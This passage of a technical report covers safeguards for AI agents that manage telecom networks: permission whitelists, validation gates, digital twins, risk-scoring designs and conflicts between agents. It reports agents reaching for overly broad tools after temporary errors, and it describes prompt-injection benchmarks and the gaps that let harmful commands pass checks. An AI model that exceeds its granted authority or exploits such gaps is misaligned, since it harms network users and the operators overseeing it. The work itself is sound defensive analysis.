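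Temporary errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five scenarios, and after trying two narrow tools in 35. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less after repeated errors. Special training cut the rate for the small model Qwen3-8B from 65% to 27%, which is still far too high to replace an enforced list. Network faults often cause these errors, such as lost connections, so agents may be most likely to use excessive authority during an outage.

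### What permission systems have achieved in tests

Most published tests of permission systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work such as banking and email while attackers hide instructions in the data. A later section covers this attack, called prompt injection. The tests are relevant here because they measure how often a permission system blocks a harmful call that the model tries to make.

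*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns each user request into a set of permissions that cover tools, the sources of their arguments, and budgets. *aiAuthZ* (2026) places a gateway with a strict whitelist on a separate machine.

| System | Test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Performance maintained |
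| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Performance maintained |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | Success down 2 points |
| seL4 agents | AgentDojo | 48% | 7% | No significant loss |
| aiAuthZ | AgentDojo banking tasks | 0% | 0% | Success down from 100% to 80% |

Each system's designers ran their own tests, with different models and attacks, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that enforced permissions can stop most attacks on a vulnerable model with a modest loss of usefulness. The aiAuthZ result is an exception because both of its models already resisted the attack, so the whitelist couldn't improve the score. The whitelist also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. That test had only 20 cases for each condition, so the size of the loss of usefulness is uncertain.

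A benchmark can also report zero successful attacks even though harm occurred. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on each tool call. In the banking tests, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. Attackers still diverted payments to recipients already on the approved list, but the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. The equivalent in a telecom network would be an agent shutting down the wrong cell from among those it is allowed to shut down.

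None of these tests involved telecom equipment. They all measured deliberate attacks, so they don't show how many honest mistakes a whitelist would stop. Such mistakes are often normal commands issued at a bad moment, which a whitelist permits.

### How permitted commands still cause harm

The whitelist protects the valley only because someone knew about cell 4 and left it off. It can also fail when conditions change. If a storm disables the neighbour that overlaps with cell 2, cell 2 may become the only source of emergency coverage in its area, but the list still permits the agent to switch it off. Preventing this requires checking the command against the current state of the network.

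Commands that are harmless individually can also cause an outage together. Suppose fifty base stations in one district each have a list of permitted commands that lets the agent switch off one cell. If the agent switches off all fifty cells on the same night, the district loses much of its coverage. This breaks no station's rules, because each list covers only that station.

A rate limit slows this down but doesn't prevent it. At five shutdowns an hour, the agent would reach fifty in ten hours if nobody switched the cells back on. The operator needs a cumulative limit on how many cells can be off at once, enforced by a central system that sees the whole district. Before it accepts another shutdown, that system could require

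*o* + *r* + 1 ≤ *K*,

where *o* is the number of cells already off in the area, *r* is the number of shutdowns it has accepted but not yet carried out, and *K* is the maximum. If *K* is six and five cells are off, two agents that ask at the same moment might each see room for one more. Including *r* prevents both from going ahead. The count *o* has to include cells that are off because of faults or maintenance, since customers lose coverage either way. The areas should be small too, because six neighbouring cells can leave a hole that six scattered ones would not.

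Limits on each agent or task can fail to limit their combined effect. ToolFence sets a budget for each task, so fifty tasks could each stay within budget while their total is too high. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several agents can combine. An energy-saving agent might switch off one cell while a maintenance agent restarts the neighbouring cell meant to cover for it. Alhindi's system fixes every permission and connection in advance, so staff can search for some dangerous combinations before the agents start. Surapani and colleagues focus mainly on agents combining pieces of private information, but they also list cumulative limits among the field's main unsolved problems.

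Broad commands are risky because they can change more than their names suggest. A whitelisted command such as "apply the energy-saving template" may change dozens of settings, and a colleague may edit the template after the security team has approved the command. NETCONF's copy operation can replace a whole configuration. NACM checks each setting that would change, but a gateway that checks only the operation's name can't distinguish a small copy from a complete replacement. Operators can reduce this problem by splitting broad tools into narrow ones and by approving a specific version of a template.

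Lists also become outdated. Bierman and Bjorklund warn that new software can add operations and data to a device that its existing rules don't cover. Refusing unknown requests by default gives some protection, which is another reason for rule 5. But a familiar field may control something new after an upgrade, and a redundant cell may lose the neighbour that backs it up when the operator redesigns the network. Old permissions can also remain after the agent has stopped needing them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping permissions minimal throughout their lifetime, and a system can do the first well without doing the second.

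The simplest failure is to have no separate list of permitted commands for the agent. An agent that logs in with an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can, and the device's log attributes its commands to the engineer. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. The remedy is to give each agent its own account, as *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) proposes.

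### Emergencies and temporary permissions

A tight list can block a repair needed in an emergency. Suppose a storm disables several cells and the best response is to raise the transmit power of cell 2. The energy-saving agent normally never needs that setting, so it isn't on the agent's list. The list would block the repair for the same reason that aiAuthZ blocked the first payment to a new recipient. Adding every setting that might someday help would solve this, but the agent would then hold dangerous permissions on ordinary nights too.

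A temporary permission avoids some of this conflict. The agent starts with little authority and requests more when a task needs it. MCP's guidance also recommends this approach, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). In the storm, an engineer could let the agent raise the power of cell 2 once, up to a stated maximum, within the next thirty minutes. Surapani and colleagues recommend limiting both the time and the number of uses, because a permission can remain valid after its purpose has ended.

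Someone still has to decide whether to grant an agent's request for more permissions. Progent uses a logic solver to compare the old rules with the proposed new ones. New rules that permit nothing extra take effect automatically, but any that permit even one additional call need approval from a person or an automatic setting. Only 6% of rule updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. The share could be much higher during an outage, when many repairs are unusual and engineers have little time. ToolFence can send a request for a missing permission to a separate language model, which is faster but brings back the risk that a model will judge wrongly.

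An agent's request for more authority is weak evidence that it needs it. Yang and colleagues found that agents turned to broader tools after temporary errors even when retrying the narrow tools would have worked. The person deciding on the request should see which narrow tools the agent tried and why they failed.

NACM rules have no end date, so the management system must remove a temporary rule itself. If the storm cuts the system's connection to the device, the rule stays in place. A login credential that expires by itself is safer. In Alhindi's system, permissions can't change while it is running, so staff would have to build and start a new version to add one.

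An agent's changes stay in place after its permission expires. Cell 2 would keep transmitting at high power after the thirty minutes, and a permission that expired halfway through a repair could leave the network worse off than before. The permission to restore the original setting should therefore last longer than the permission to change it, and the executor should hold the restore permission so that restoring service doesn't depend on the agent.

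## How can a change be checked before it reaches the network?

A whitelisted command can still be wrong for the network's current state, so validation tests each change before execution. The tests range from checking the command's format to trying it on a copy of the network.

### The gate

Bilal and colleagues describe these tests as a gate that the model can't bypass. A command passes only if three conditions hold together:

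*g*(*a*, *E*, *Π*) = 1 if *Π*(*a*) = 1 and *I*(*x* ⊕ *a*) = 1 and Integrity(*E*) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here *a* is the proposed command, and *Π*(*a*) = 1 means that the operator's written policy allows it. The network's current state is *x*, and *x* ⊕ *a* is the state the command would produce, so *I*(*x* ⊕ *a*) = 1 means that the new state satisfies every invariant. *E* is the evidence behind the proposal, such as measurements and logs. The integrity condition requires this evidence to have a known origin and be internally consistent. Failing any condition blocks the command, so strong evidence can't make up for a broken invariant.

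Nobody can observe *x* ⊕ *a*, the network's state after the command, before the command runs, so software has to predict it from a model of the network. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a gate that works perfectly guarantees only the policies and invariants in its model. An approved command can still cause an outage if the model leaves out something relevant, its readings of the network are out of date, the checker has a bug, or the device doesn't carry out the command as expected.

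Suppose two parallel links connect a city to the rest of the network. Each has a capacity of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and carries 60 Gb/s. An agent finds transmission errors on one link and proposes to take it out of service for repair.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it assumes | Result for this command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The command has a valid form and permitted values | The data model matches the device's software | Pass |
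| Written policy | No rule forbids the command | Somebody wrote the relevant rule | Pass |
| Routing analysis | Traffic still has a path that meets the invariants | The model reproduces the routers' behaviour | Pass |
| Capacity simulation | The remaining links can carry the traffic | The traffic figures are current | Fail |
| Trial on a digital twin | The change worked in the situations tried | The copy matches the live network | Depends on the traffic in the trial |

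### Syntax, schema and policy

A syntax check confirms that the device can read the command, and a schema check compares the command's fields and values with the data model. The agent's command to shut down a link passes both because "shut down" is a normal setting for a link.

Newer models make fewer syntax errors. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) found them in 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. That test involved computer programs rather than router configurations, but it suggests that format checks will catch a shrinking share of agents' mistakes.

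Operators can also write their policies as code, so that software checks every command against them. A rule might forbid work on core links during an election, or limit each change to one region. Another might let an agent take one of two parallel links out of service if the other is working.

In the formula, *Π* depends on the command and *I* depends on the resulting state. A rule against shutting down either link when both are more than half full would bring the two closer and catch this mistake. The rule is hard to extend to a network where traffic from a closed link spreads over dozens of others, so the operator there has to calculate the resulting state.

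### How Batfish analyses routing

Batfish is an open-source tool that predicts how a network will forward traffic. *Neural language models for network configuration* (2022) calls it a popular example of software that builds this prediction from the routers' configuration files. It works in four steps:

1. It reads every router's configuration and translates the manufacturers' different languages into a common form.
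2. It simulates the routing protocols. The simulated routers exchange routes and update their tables until the tables stop changing.
3. It records where each router would send traffic for each destination.
4. It follows the traffic from router to router and tests the resulting paths.

To test a change, the operator runs the analysis on the current and proposed configurations and compares the results. Bilal and colleagues define four common invariants for these paths:

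- Reachability: traffic from a given source arrives at its destination.
- Isolation: traffic from a given source never arrives at a given destination.
- Waypointing: traffic arrives, and passes through a required device such as a firewall on the way.
- Loop freedom: no router appears twice on the path.

The agent's command passes a reachability check because the second link still connects the city. A stricter invariant might require the city to stay connected after any further link failure. Both the command and any repair on either link would violate that invariant, so an operator would probably have to suspend it during maintenance.

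A single Batfish simulation covers every destination in the model, but only for one set of working links and one set of routes from outside networks. Testing failures one by one soon takes too long. A network with 1,000 links has 499,500 pairs of links that could fail together, and testing them all at one second per pair would take almost six days.

*Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) describes a stronger method, symbolic verification. The verifier represents each link as a variable that can be up or down, and writes the routing rules as logical formulas. A solver then searches for any combination of failures that breaks the invariant. If it proves that none exists, the invariant holds for every combination in the model.

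### Capacity and old readings

Neither kind of routing analysis measures how full the links are. A capacity simulation starts from a demand matrix, a table of how much traffic enters the network at each router *i* and leaves at each router *j*. It takes the paths from the routing model and adds up the demand on each link. The change passes if

*L*ₖ ≤ *C*ₖ for every link *k*,

where *L*ₖ is the predicted load and *C*ₖ is the capacity. With one of the city's links out of service, the other would have to carry 60 + 60 = 120 Gb/s. Its capacity is 100, so the check fails. Without the check, 20 Gb/s of traffic would have to slow down, take another route or be lost.

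If the simulator uses readings from the previous night, when each link carried 45 Gb/s, it calculates a load of 90 Gb/s and passes the command. The link then overloads as soon as the command runs, even though the simulator's arithmetic and routing model are correct.

A safety margin helps a little. If the operator allowed links to fill only to 80%, the check would reject 90 Gb/s but would still pass readings of 35 Gb/s each. A better remedy is for the gate's integrity condition to refuse readings older than, say, five minutes, though this fails if a collector puts a new timestamp on old data.

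Wrong inputs are a common cause of outages. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied every major outage over five years in one large cloud company's network. More than a third began with incorrect information about traffic or topology reaching the central controller. In one case, a software update stopped data collectors from waiting for every router to report. The controller received a map that lacked about a third of the available capacity, calculated the best routes for that map, and caused congestion. Its input checks confirmed only that the map wasn't empty and that no region was missing entirely.

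CrossCheck compares the controller's inputs with live signals from the routers. For example, the traffic counters at the two ends of a link should match, and on 95% of links they differed by less than 4%. CrossCheck uses redundant measurements like these to correct faulty counters, then compares the corrected link loads with the loads implied by the demand matrix, one of the controller's inputs. In one network, it accepted the matrix if the two sets of loads agreed within about 5.6% on more than 71.4% of links.

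CrossCheck ran beside the live network for four weeks, but could not block anything. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known case of bad input. One case is too few to establish a detection rate, although the system also caught errors as small as 5% in simulations.

CrossCheck would probably catch a demand matrix made up entirely of last night's readings, because most links would show a mismatch. If the figures were old only for the city, the network as a whole could still pass the 71.4% threshold. A gate for agents should therefore also compare the readings for the links that a command affects. This helps only if the routers' counters are current and accurate. A later section covers deliberately falsified readings.

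### Trials on a digital twin

A digital twin can combine the routing model and the traffic simulation, and some twins also emulate the network using the routers' real software. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, compare models, emulation and physical copies. Models cover the largest networks but reproduce them least faithfully. Emulation captures quirks of a manufacturer's software that a model misses, but it needs far more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful but is usually practical only for a small part of a network.

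A trial on an emulated network also covers fewer failures than formal analysis does. The network settles into one state at a time, so the trial tests only the failures that engineers reproduce. An operator that needs realism and coverage has to use both methods.

Aether, developed by engineers at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, uses GPT-4o agents to plan and run the tests. After a person or another system writes a change, the agents read its stated purpose, assess which devices it affects, draw up a test plan and carry it out on the digital twin. A person makes the final decision. The twin includes Batfish and two traffic simulators, one of which is a neural network that quickly predicts delays and losses. Emulation is planned for a later version.

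The team tested Aether on eight kinds of change, each with a correct version and a faulty one. It blocked 94% of the faulty changes, but only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Since the test used equal numbers of correct and faulty changes, Aether must also have blocked about half of the correct ones. Many false alarms came from tests that needed data the twin didn't have.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use, where most changes are correct. If 5 of every 100 changes were faulty and the same rates applied, Aether would block nearly all 5 along with about 50 correct ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, and engineers might start to ignore them. Precision was higher, at 89%, for the test aimed at each change's main risk, so an operator could let that test block a change and treat failures in the other tests as warnings.

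The team also recreated two past incidents from a large internet provider on a laboratory network of 25 routers. Aether rejected the faulty change every time. In one of the incidents, a router announced that it could reach a range of addresses but lacked the routes needed to reach them. Other routers divided traffic between it and a working router, so half of the connections failed. A simple connectivity test would have passed about half the time. Aether caught the fault because its agents used the purpose of the change to test for the specific routes that should and shouldn't exist afterwards.

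### Unsafe steps towards a safe result

A plan can pass all of these checks even if its final state is dangerous to reach. Suppose the repair fails the capacity check, and an engineer adds a new 100 Gb/s link to the plan. Once the new link is on and the faulty one is off, two links carry 60 Gb/s each, so the plan passes every check. But if the faulty link shuts down before the new one is ready, all 120 Gb/s goes to the one remaining link in the meantime.

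Routing changes have the same problem. Suppose router A sends traffic for a data centre to router B, which has a direct connection. The operator wants B to send the traffic to A instead, which also has a direct connection. Neither arrangement contains a loop, but if B changes first, it sends packets to A while A is still sending them to B, and they circulate until the routers discard them. The traffic always arrives if A changes first.

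Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants to hold throughout the change, as NetArena's safety score does. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation. If a change affects *n* routers and they can update in any order, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of old and new configurations, or more than a million for twenty routers.

Research on consistent network updates offers one main way to avoid checking every intermediate state the network could pass through during a change. The operator searches for a safe order of steps and waits for each step to take effect before starting the next, but some changes have no safe order.

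The other way is to keep both versions in place for a while. The operator installs the new forwarding rules beside the old ones, and routers at the edge of the network label each packet with a version number. Every router applies the rules for that version. Once the new rules are everywhere, the edge routers start using the new version number, and the operator deletes the old rules after the last packets with the old number have left the network. Each packet follows either the old path or the new one from start to finish, so the mixture of rules that caused the loop can't occur.

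This method needs equipment that can use the labels and has space for two sets of rules. It is better suited to networks where a central controller sets the forwarding rules than to those where routers calculate their own tables. It doesn't prevent overload, because packets on the old and new paths can share a link during the switch. The operator must still check capacity for the transition, or roll out the change in stages and watch the measurements.

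### Verifiers in a loop with language models

A checker can also help an agent correct its own work. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop. The model writes a configuration, and a verifier applies it to a test network and reports which connections failed. Software turns each failure into a specific instruction, such as to define a missing neighbour, and the model tries again until the configuration passes.

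Without such a loop, models do poorly on large networks. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks with between 20 and 754 routers. The average network had about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults affected about 50 of them. Each model had one attempt at each network, with a retry only if its answer was in an unreadable format, and Batfish then tested the result.

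GPT-5.2 did best, but it completely repaired only 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 24.3% and caused fewer new problems. New violations made up 3.5% of all violations counted in its runs, compared with 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's success rates are probably higher. The test still shows that the most successful model can also do more damage than other models.

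In an early experiment on which errors feedback can remove, Mondal, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a Cisco router configuration into the language of Juniper, another manufacturer (*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, 2023). Batfish found the syntax errors, and a second tool, Campion, found differences in behaviour between the original and the translation. The team used a fixed template to turn each finding into a short prompt for GPT-4.

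The first translation contained several errors, and the final one passed both tools after about 20 automatic prompts and two from a person. Automatic prompts fixed six of the eight types of error that the team lists, including missing routing policies and wrong link costs. The other two concerned which address ranges a rule matched and which routes passed from one protocol to another. For the second, GPT-4 usually changed nothing until a person told it which condition to add. It also introduced new errors while fixing old ones, and sometimes brought back ones it had already fixed.

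In a second task, GPT-4 had to configure seven routers so that internet providers couldn't send traffic to each other through the network. When the team reported a failure of the whole network, GPT-4 switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It succeeded when each router had its own small policy and the feedback named the faulty part. Both tasks were small demonstrations in which the researchers copied the prompts by hand, so they provide little evidence about typical success rates.

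Chip design offers a clearer comparison of results before and after feedback. *REFORGE* (2026) tested models that repair hardware code, counting a run as successful if it produced at least one repair that passed the checks:

| Information given to the model | Successful runs, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The basic prompt | 32 (51%) |
| The same, plus the relevant parts of the design | 45 (71%) |
| The same, plus the reason the last attempt failed | 51 (81%) |

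Better information about the design added 13 successful runs and the checker's diagnosis added six more, but 12 runs still failed. If the same holds for networks, an operator should give an agent good topology data as well as a verifier.

Repeated attempts also add risk because each one gives a faulty change another chance to pass. Suppose a checker misses 6% of faulty changes, as Aether did, and an agent submits ten faulty versions in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The operator should limit the number of attempts and test the final version with a check the agent hasn't already used for feedback.

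The final check should also compare the new configuration with the original. A model can satisfy a complaint about a faulty rule by deleting the rule, along with whatever it protected. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a framework for repairing cloud configuration files, makes this comparison one of the three checks a repair must pass.

### Missing invariants

A verifier can't detect that a change breaks a requirement unless someone has specified that requirement, and large networks have too many to write by hand. The networks in the repair benchmark satisfied an average of 12,700 separate properties, with a maximum of 598,000. These were extracted automatically by running Batfish on each working network and recording which routers could reach which destinations, and by what paths.

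An operator can also extract a list of properties from a live network and then flag any change in the list. But the software can't distinguish intended properties from accidental ones. If a forgotten rule exposes a private server to the internet, the list will include that exposure as something to preserve. Staff have to review the most important properties and mark the ones that each change is supposed to alter.

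Extraction also misses anything outside the model. The cell that provides a valley's only emergency coverage would be invisible to Batfish, which models routing rather than radio signals. To protect the valley, the operator needs a coverage map and an invariant such as

Σ *s*(*c*) · *r*(*c*, *p*) ≥ 1 for every inhabited place *p*,

where the sum runs over all cells, *s*(*c*) is 1 if cell *c* is on, and *r*(*c*, *p*) is 1 if that cell can carry an emergency call from *p*. Turning off the idle cell would reduce the sum to zero for the valley, so the gate would reject the command whatever the traffic counter showed. The protection would then depend on the accuracy of the coverage map.

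Agents that write their own test plans can leave out important checks. In the two recreated incidents, Aether's plans covered an average of 92% and 96% of the experts' requirements. The plans omitted the end-to-end traffic test in a quarter of the runs for one incident, and the check that certain routes had disappeared in 11% of the runs for the other. An operator can avoid this by requiring a fixed set of tests and letting the agent add to it.

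Bilal and colleagues suggest a way to detect some missing requirements. If two changes pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the written requirements don't determine which one the operator wants. The agent should then ask the operator a specific question instead of choosing for itself.

### Outdated twins and faulty checkers

A twin starts to become outdated as soon as it copies the network, because staff make urgent repairs by hand, links fail, and other agents apply changes. If the city's links carried 40 Gb/s each, two agents could each test shutting down a different link on the same copy. Both tests could pass, but the two shutdowns together would cut off the city.

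Aether handles this by numbering its copies of the network and tying each test to one of them. If the live network has since changed in a part that the tested change also affects, the system requires an update and a new test. It finds differences by comparing short digital fingerprints of each device's settings, so it can repeat only the checks those differences affect. Because it can detect only differences that reach the twin, the program that commits the change should read the affected devices once more and stop if they don't match the tested copy.

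The checker's model of the network can also be wrong. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever found that the published standard for one routing feature compares two properties of a route in one order, while the router software they studied reverses that order. A verifier that followed the standard could predict the wrong route. They note that well-known verifiers have contained such errors and that software updates can introduce new ones. A bug in an audit tool also let through the command that caused Facebook's 2021 outage.

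They propose comparing the verifier with a trusted simulator or real router software, and having a coding agent correct the verifier wherever the two disagree. In their tests, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 added support for three new features to a small verifier, at a cost of $19 to $42 each. A second agent kept writing new tests, which often exposed errors in versions that had passed all the earlier ones. Every finished version agreed with its reference on all of its tests, which numbered between 544 and 648. The team acknowledges that running out of new tests doesn't prove no errors remain.

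An operator can also measure a checker's reliability by regularly giving it changes with known faults. If the checker crashes or runs out of time, the system should block the change. Otherwise, a checker failure while the network is under the most strain would let unchecked changes through.

### The cost of checking at scale

Full verification can be slow even on small networks. In the same study, the two models wrote different versions of one verifier feature that gave identical answers. One version took 0.16 seconds to check whether traffic could survive any single link failure in an 18-router network, while the other hadn't finished after 20 minutes. The slow version considered many paths that could never occur. The agent that wrote it cut the time to 0.4 seconds after it was told to make the feature work on larger networks.

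The usual way to save time is to recheck only what a change affects. For example, the repair benchmark recalculates paths only for destinations whose forwarding has changed. This is safe as long as the software identifies every effect, which is difficult when one protocol's routes depend on another's.

Many operators don't use verifiers. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever cite a survey in which the most common reason operators gave was that the tools don't support the protocols and features on their networks. These operators could still use schema, policy and capacity checks, and limit their agents to the parts of the network that a verifier covers.

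Aether took about six minutes for each recreated incident. That is acceptable for planned maintenance but far too slow for an xApp, which has to act within a second. Traffic can also rise during those six minutes and make a correct capacity check out of date, so the program that executes the command should read the load on both of the city's links again just before it shuts one down.

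## How does a system decide which commands need closer scrutiny?

Operators can't check every command as thoroughly as they check the most dangerous ones. An energy-saving agent that switches 1,000 cells off and on again every night issues about 60,000 commands a month. At one minute per command, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, or full-time work for about six engineers. Simulations and checks by other models also take time and computing power. Operators therefore grade commands by risk and keep the slow checks for those that could do the most harm.

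If the system grades a dangerous command as low risk, the command gets only a light check. Rogers, for example, had lowered the risk rating of the work that led to its 2022 outage.

### The Guard Rail Validation score

Sharma's design, Guard Rail Validation (GRV), scores each command on six dimensions, including the type of service affected. Some 5G networks run each type of service on its own network slice.

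| Dimension | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 for one network element, 2 for several, 3 for a slice, 4 for the whole network | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 for reading, 1 for configuring, 2 for activating, 3 for deactivating, 4 for shutting down | 1 |
| Service affected | 1 for simple connected devices, 2 for mobile broadband, 3 for services that need very fast and reliable connections, 4 for emergency service | 1.5 |
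| Agent's autonomy | 0 if it only advises, 1 if it works under supervision, 2 if it acts alone | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0 if staff can undo the action immediately, 1 if undoing it takes time, 2 if they can't undo it | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 for normal, 1 for frequent repeats, 2 for contradictory changes or many agents changing the same thing | 1.5 |

The total is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the number of points on dimension *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The maximum is 4 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 21. The management system, not the agent, determines the type of action. The total then determines the check:

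| Score | Band | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | The command runs immediately, and the system logs it |
| 5–8 | Medium | Software compares the command with limits set by the operator |
| 9–12 | High | One independent validator decides |
| 13 or more | Critical | Several validators vote |

The limits in the medium band can cover a value, a rate or a fixed requirement. Sharma's examples are a transmit power between 0 and 46 dBm, at most five changes to handover policy a minute, and a minimum number of cells in each coverage area.

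For commands in the high band, the validator returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". A "disagree" result blocks the command. If the result is "uncertain" or doesn't arrive in time, the system delays the command, reduces its scope or escalates it, depending on the operator's policy.

For commands in the critical band, two of three validators must agree by default, or all three if the command affects emergency service. A validator can be another model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state. It must differ from the agent in its model design, training data or method, and no agent may validate its own commands.

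With the default weights, any change by an agent that acts alone scores at least 5.5, so it always gets more than a log entry. However, Sharma's procedure for the two higher bands omits the medium band's limit check. An operator would do better to run that check on every command, since it takes little compute, and use the validators as a further check. A minimum number of cells per area could stop the idle-cell command before it reached a validator.

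### Scoring the idle cell

The idle-cell command affects one element (1 point), deactivates it (3) and concerns emergency service (4, with a weight of 1.5). The agent acts alone (2), undoing the change takes some time (1), and the recent pattern is normal (0):

*S* = 1 + 3 + (4 × 1.5) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13.

This puts the command in the critical band. In Sharma's worked example, a rule-based validator approves the shutdown because the cell has no traffic. A machine-learning validator rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage in the area, and a constraint checker rejects it because it would break the minimum coverage requirement. The command gets only one of the three required votes, so the system blocks it and notifies the operator.

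But 13 is the lowest score in the critical band. If the operator had labelled the agent "supervised", the score would be 12 and a single validator would decide. Rating the shutdown as immediately reversible would have the same effect. If that single validator were the one that looked only at traffic, the cell would be shut down. In a network without slices, GRV treats every service as mobile broadband by default, so the score would fall to 10. None of these changes would make the shutdown less dangerous for people in the valley.

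Adding up points also lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. In a network without slices, a configuration change to every router might score 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 11. That is lower than the published score for the idle cell, even though one wrong value could bring down the whole network. Operators can set separate policies for particular services, agents and actions, and could use these to send a few kinds of command to the top band whatever their total.

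The pattern score has a similar gap. Sharma's algorithm keeps a separate history for each combination of agent, setting and target. If one agent switched off fifty neighbouring cells in a night, each shutdown would count as the first of its kind, so GRV would still need the cumulative limit described earlier.

Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move commands between bands, and recommends running the system in a logging-only mode before it blocks anything. GRV is still a design, so nobody knows how it would distribute real commands among the bands or how many harmful ones it would catch. An operator could start by scoring its own past changes, including those that caused outages, to see which checks they would have received.

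### When a validator is missing

GRV often falls back to a weaker check when it can't carry out the required one:

- If too few validators answer a critical command, one validator decides.
- If no sufficiently different validator exists for a high-band command, the system uses the limit check.
- If the operator has set no limits for the parameter, the command passes the limit check and the system adds a note to the log.

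A high-band command could therefore run without any real check if it changed a parameter with no limits and no suitable validator existed. If only the validator that checks traffic responded in time, its vote alone could switch off the idle cell. Validators probably time out most often when the network is already having problems.

These fallbacks conflict with another of Sharma's rules, which requires the system to escalate high and critical commands to the operator when validators are unavailable. GRV blocks a critical command if no validator responds, but Sharma doesn't explain which rule takes precedence in the other cases. It would be safer to escalate in all of them.

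Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, describe a gate that refuses a command when required evidence is missing. In their system, PRGA, the agent sends its own risk score with each proposal, but the executor calculates another:

*r* = 0.3*φ* + 0.3*σ* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*n*.

Here *φ* is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for a low-, medium- or high-risk type of action. The other terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how old the agent's data is (*σ*), how strongly the command conflicts with others (*c*), and how busy the affected equipment is (*n*). For energy saving, a command that scores up to 0.30 can go ahead if it also passes the other local checks, and the executor refuses anything that scores 0.80 or more. For scores in between, the executor normally collects more evidence for its validators. It must do so whenever the two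 risk scores differ by more than 0.15, and any veto stops the command.

PRGA would give the idle cell a very low score. Putting a cell to sleep is a medium-risk action, so with fresh data, no conflicts and no traffic, *r* = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The formula has no term for emergency service. PRGA checks service requirements separately and requires more evidence when it can't determine whether a command meets them, but this check would include emergency coverage only if someone had listed it as a requirement. The two scores therefore put the same command at opposite ends of the scale.

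The team tested the gate in simulation. In the energy-saving task, PRGA took unsafe actions in 0.97% of decision periods. A simpler rule, which refused commands when the affected cells were too busy, had the same rate, scored higher on energy saving and never handed a decision to a person. When the team varied PRGA's weights and thresholds at random, the median share of commands that were unsafe but still approved was 0.7%, and the 95th percentile was 2.4%. The simulator used a formula to decide which actions were unsafe, so these rates can't predict results on a live network. They still suggest that an operator should compare any elaborate score with a simple rule before adopting it.

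Automated risk scoring can produce many false alarms. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven methods on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office work under attack. Its own method missed 3.9% of risky actions but flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. If that rate applied to the 2,000 nightly commands in the energy-saving example, more than 700 harmless commands a night would go to closer scrutiny. Another method missed 5.0% of risky actions and flagged 89.8% of harmless ones, which leaves almost no benefit from grading.

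### Conflicts between agents

Two commands can each deserve a low score and still cause harm together. *ZODIAC* (2026) sets out three kinds of conflict between radio applications, following the O-RAN Alliance:

- In a direct conflict, applications send different values for the same setting. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power and another lowers it.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same measurement. A change in power can alter the data speeds that a load-balancing application is trying to improve.
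- In an implicit conflict, each application respects its own limits, but their combined actions break a requirement of the whole system.

Energy saving and load balancing can conflict implicitly. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a case in which running both leaves many users with a weak signal and causes more handovers to fail.

GRV detects only direct conflicts. Before it releases a command, it checks whether another pending command would change the same equipment in the opposite way. If so, it gives priority to the more critical service, then to urgent repairs, then to the agent with the better record. Operator rules come next, and the order of arrival breaks any remaining tie.

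Two agents could still undo each other's changes every ten minutes without having commands pending at the same time. GRV's check for contradictory changes might also miss this, because its algorithm keeps a separate history for each agent.

To prevent some direct conflicts, PRGA lets an agent reserve a resource, and a guard refuses commands from others until the reservation ends. In 72 pairs of four-minute tests on an emulated radio network, at least one command broke another agent's reservation in 66 of the 72 tests without the guard and in none of the tests with it. The guard also reduced the share of other requests that succeeded by about eight percentage points, partly because it sometimes refused commands from the agent that held the reservation.

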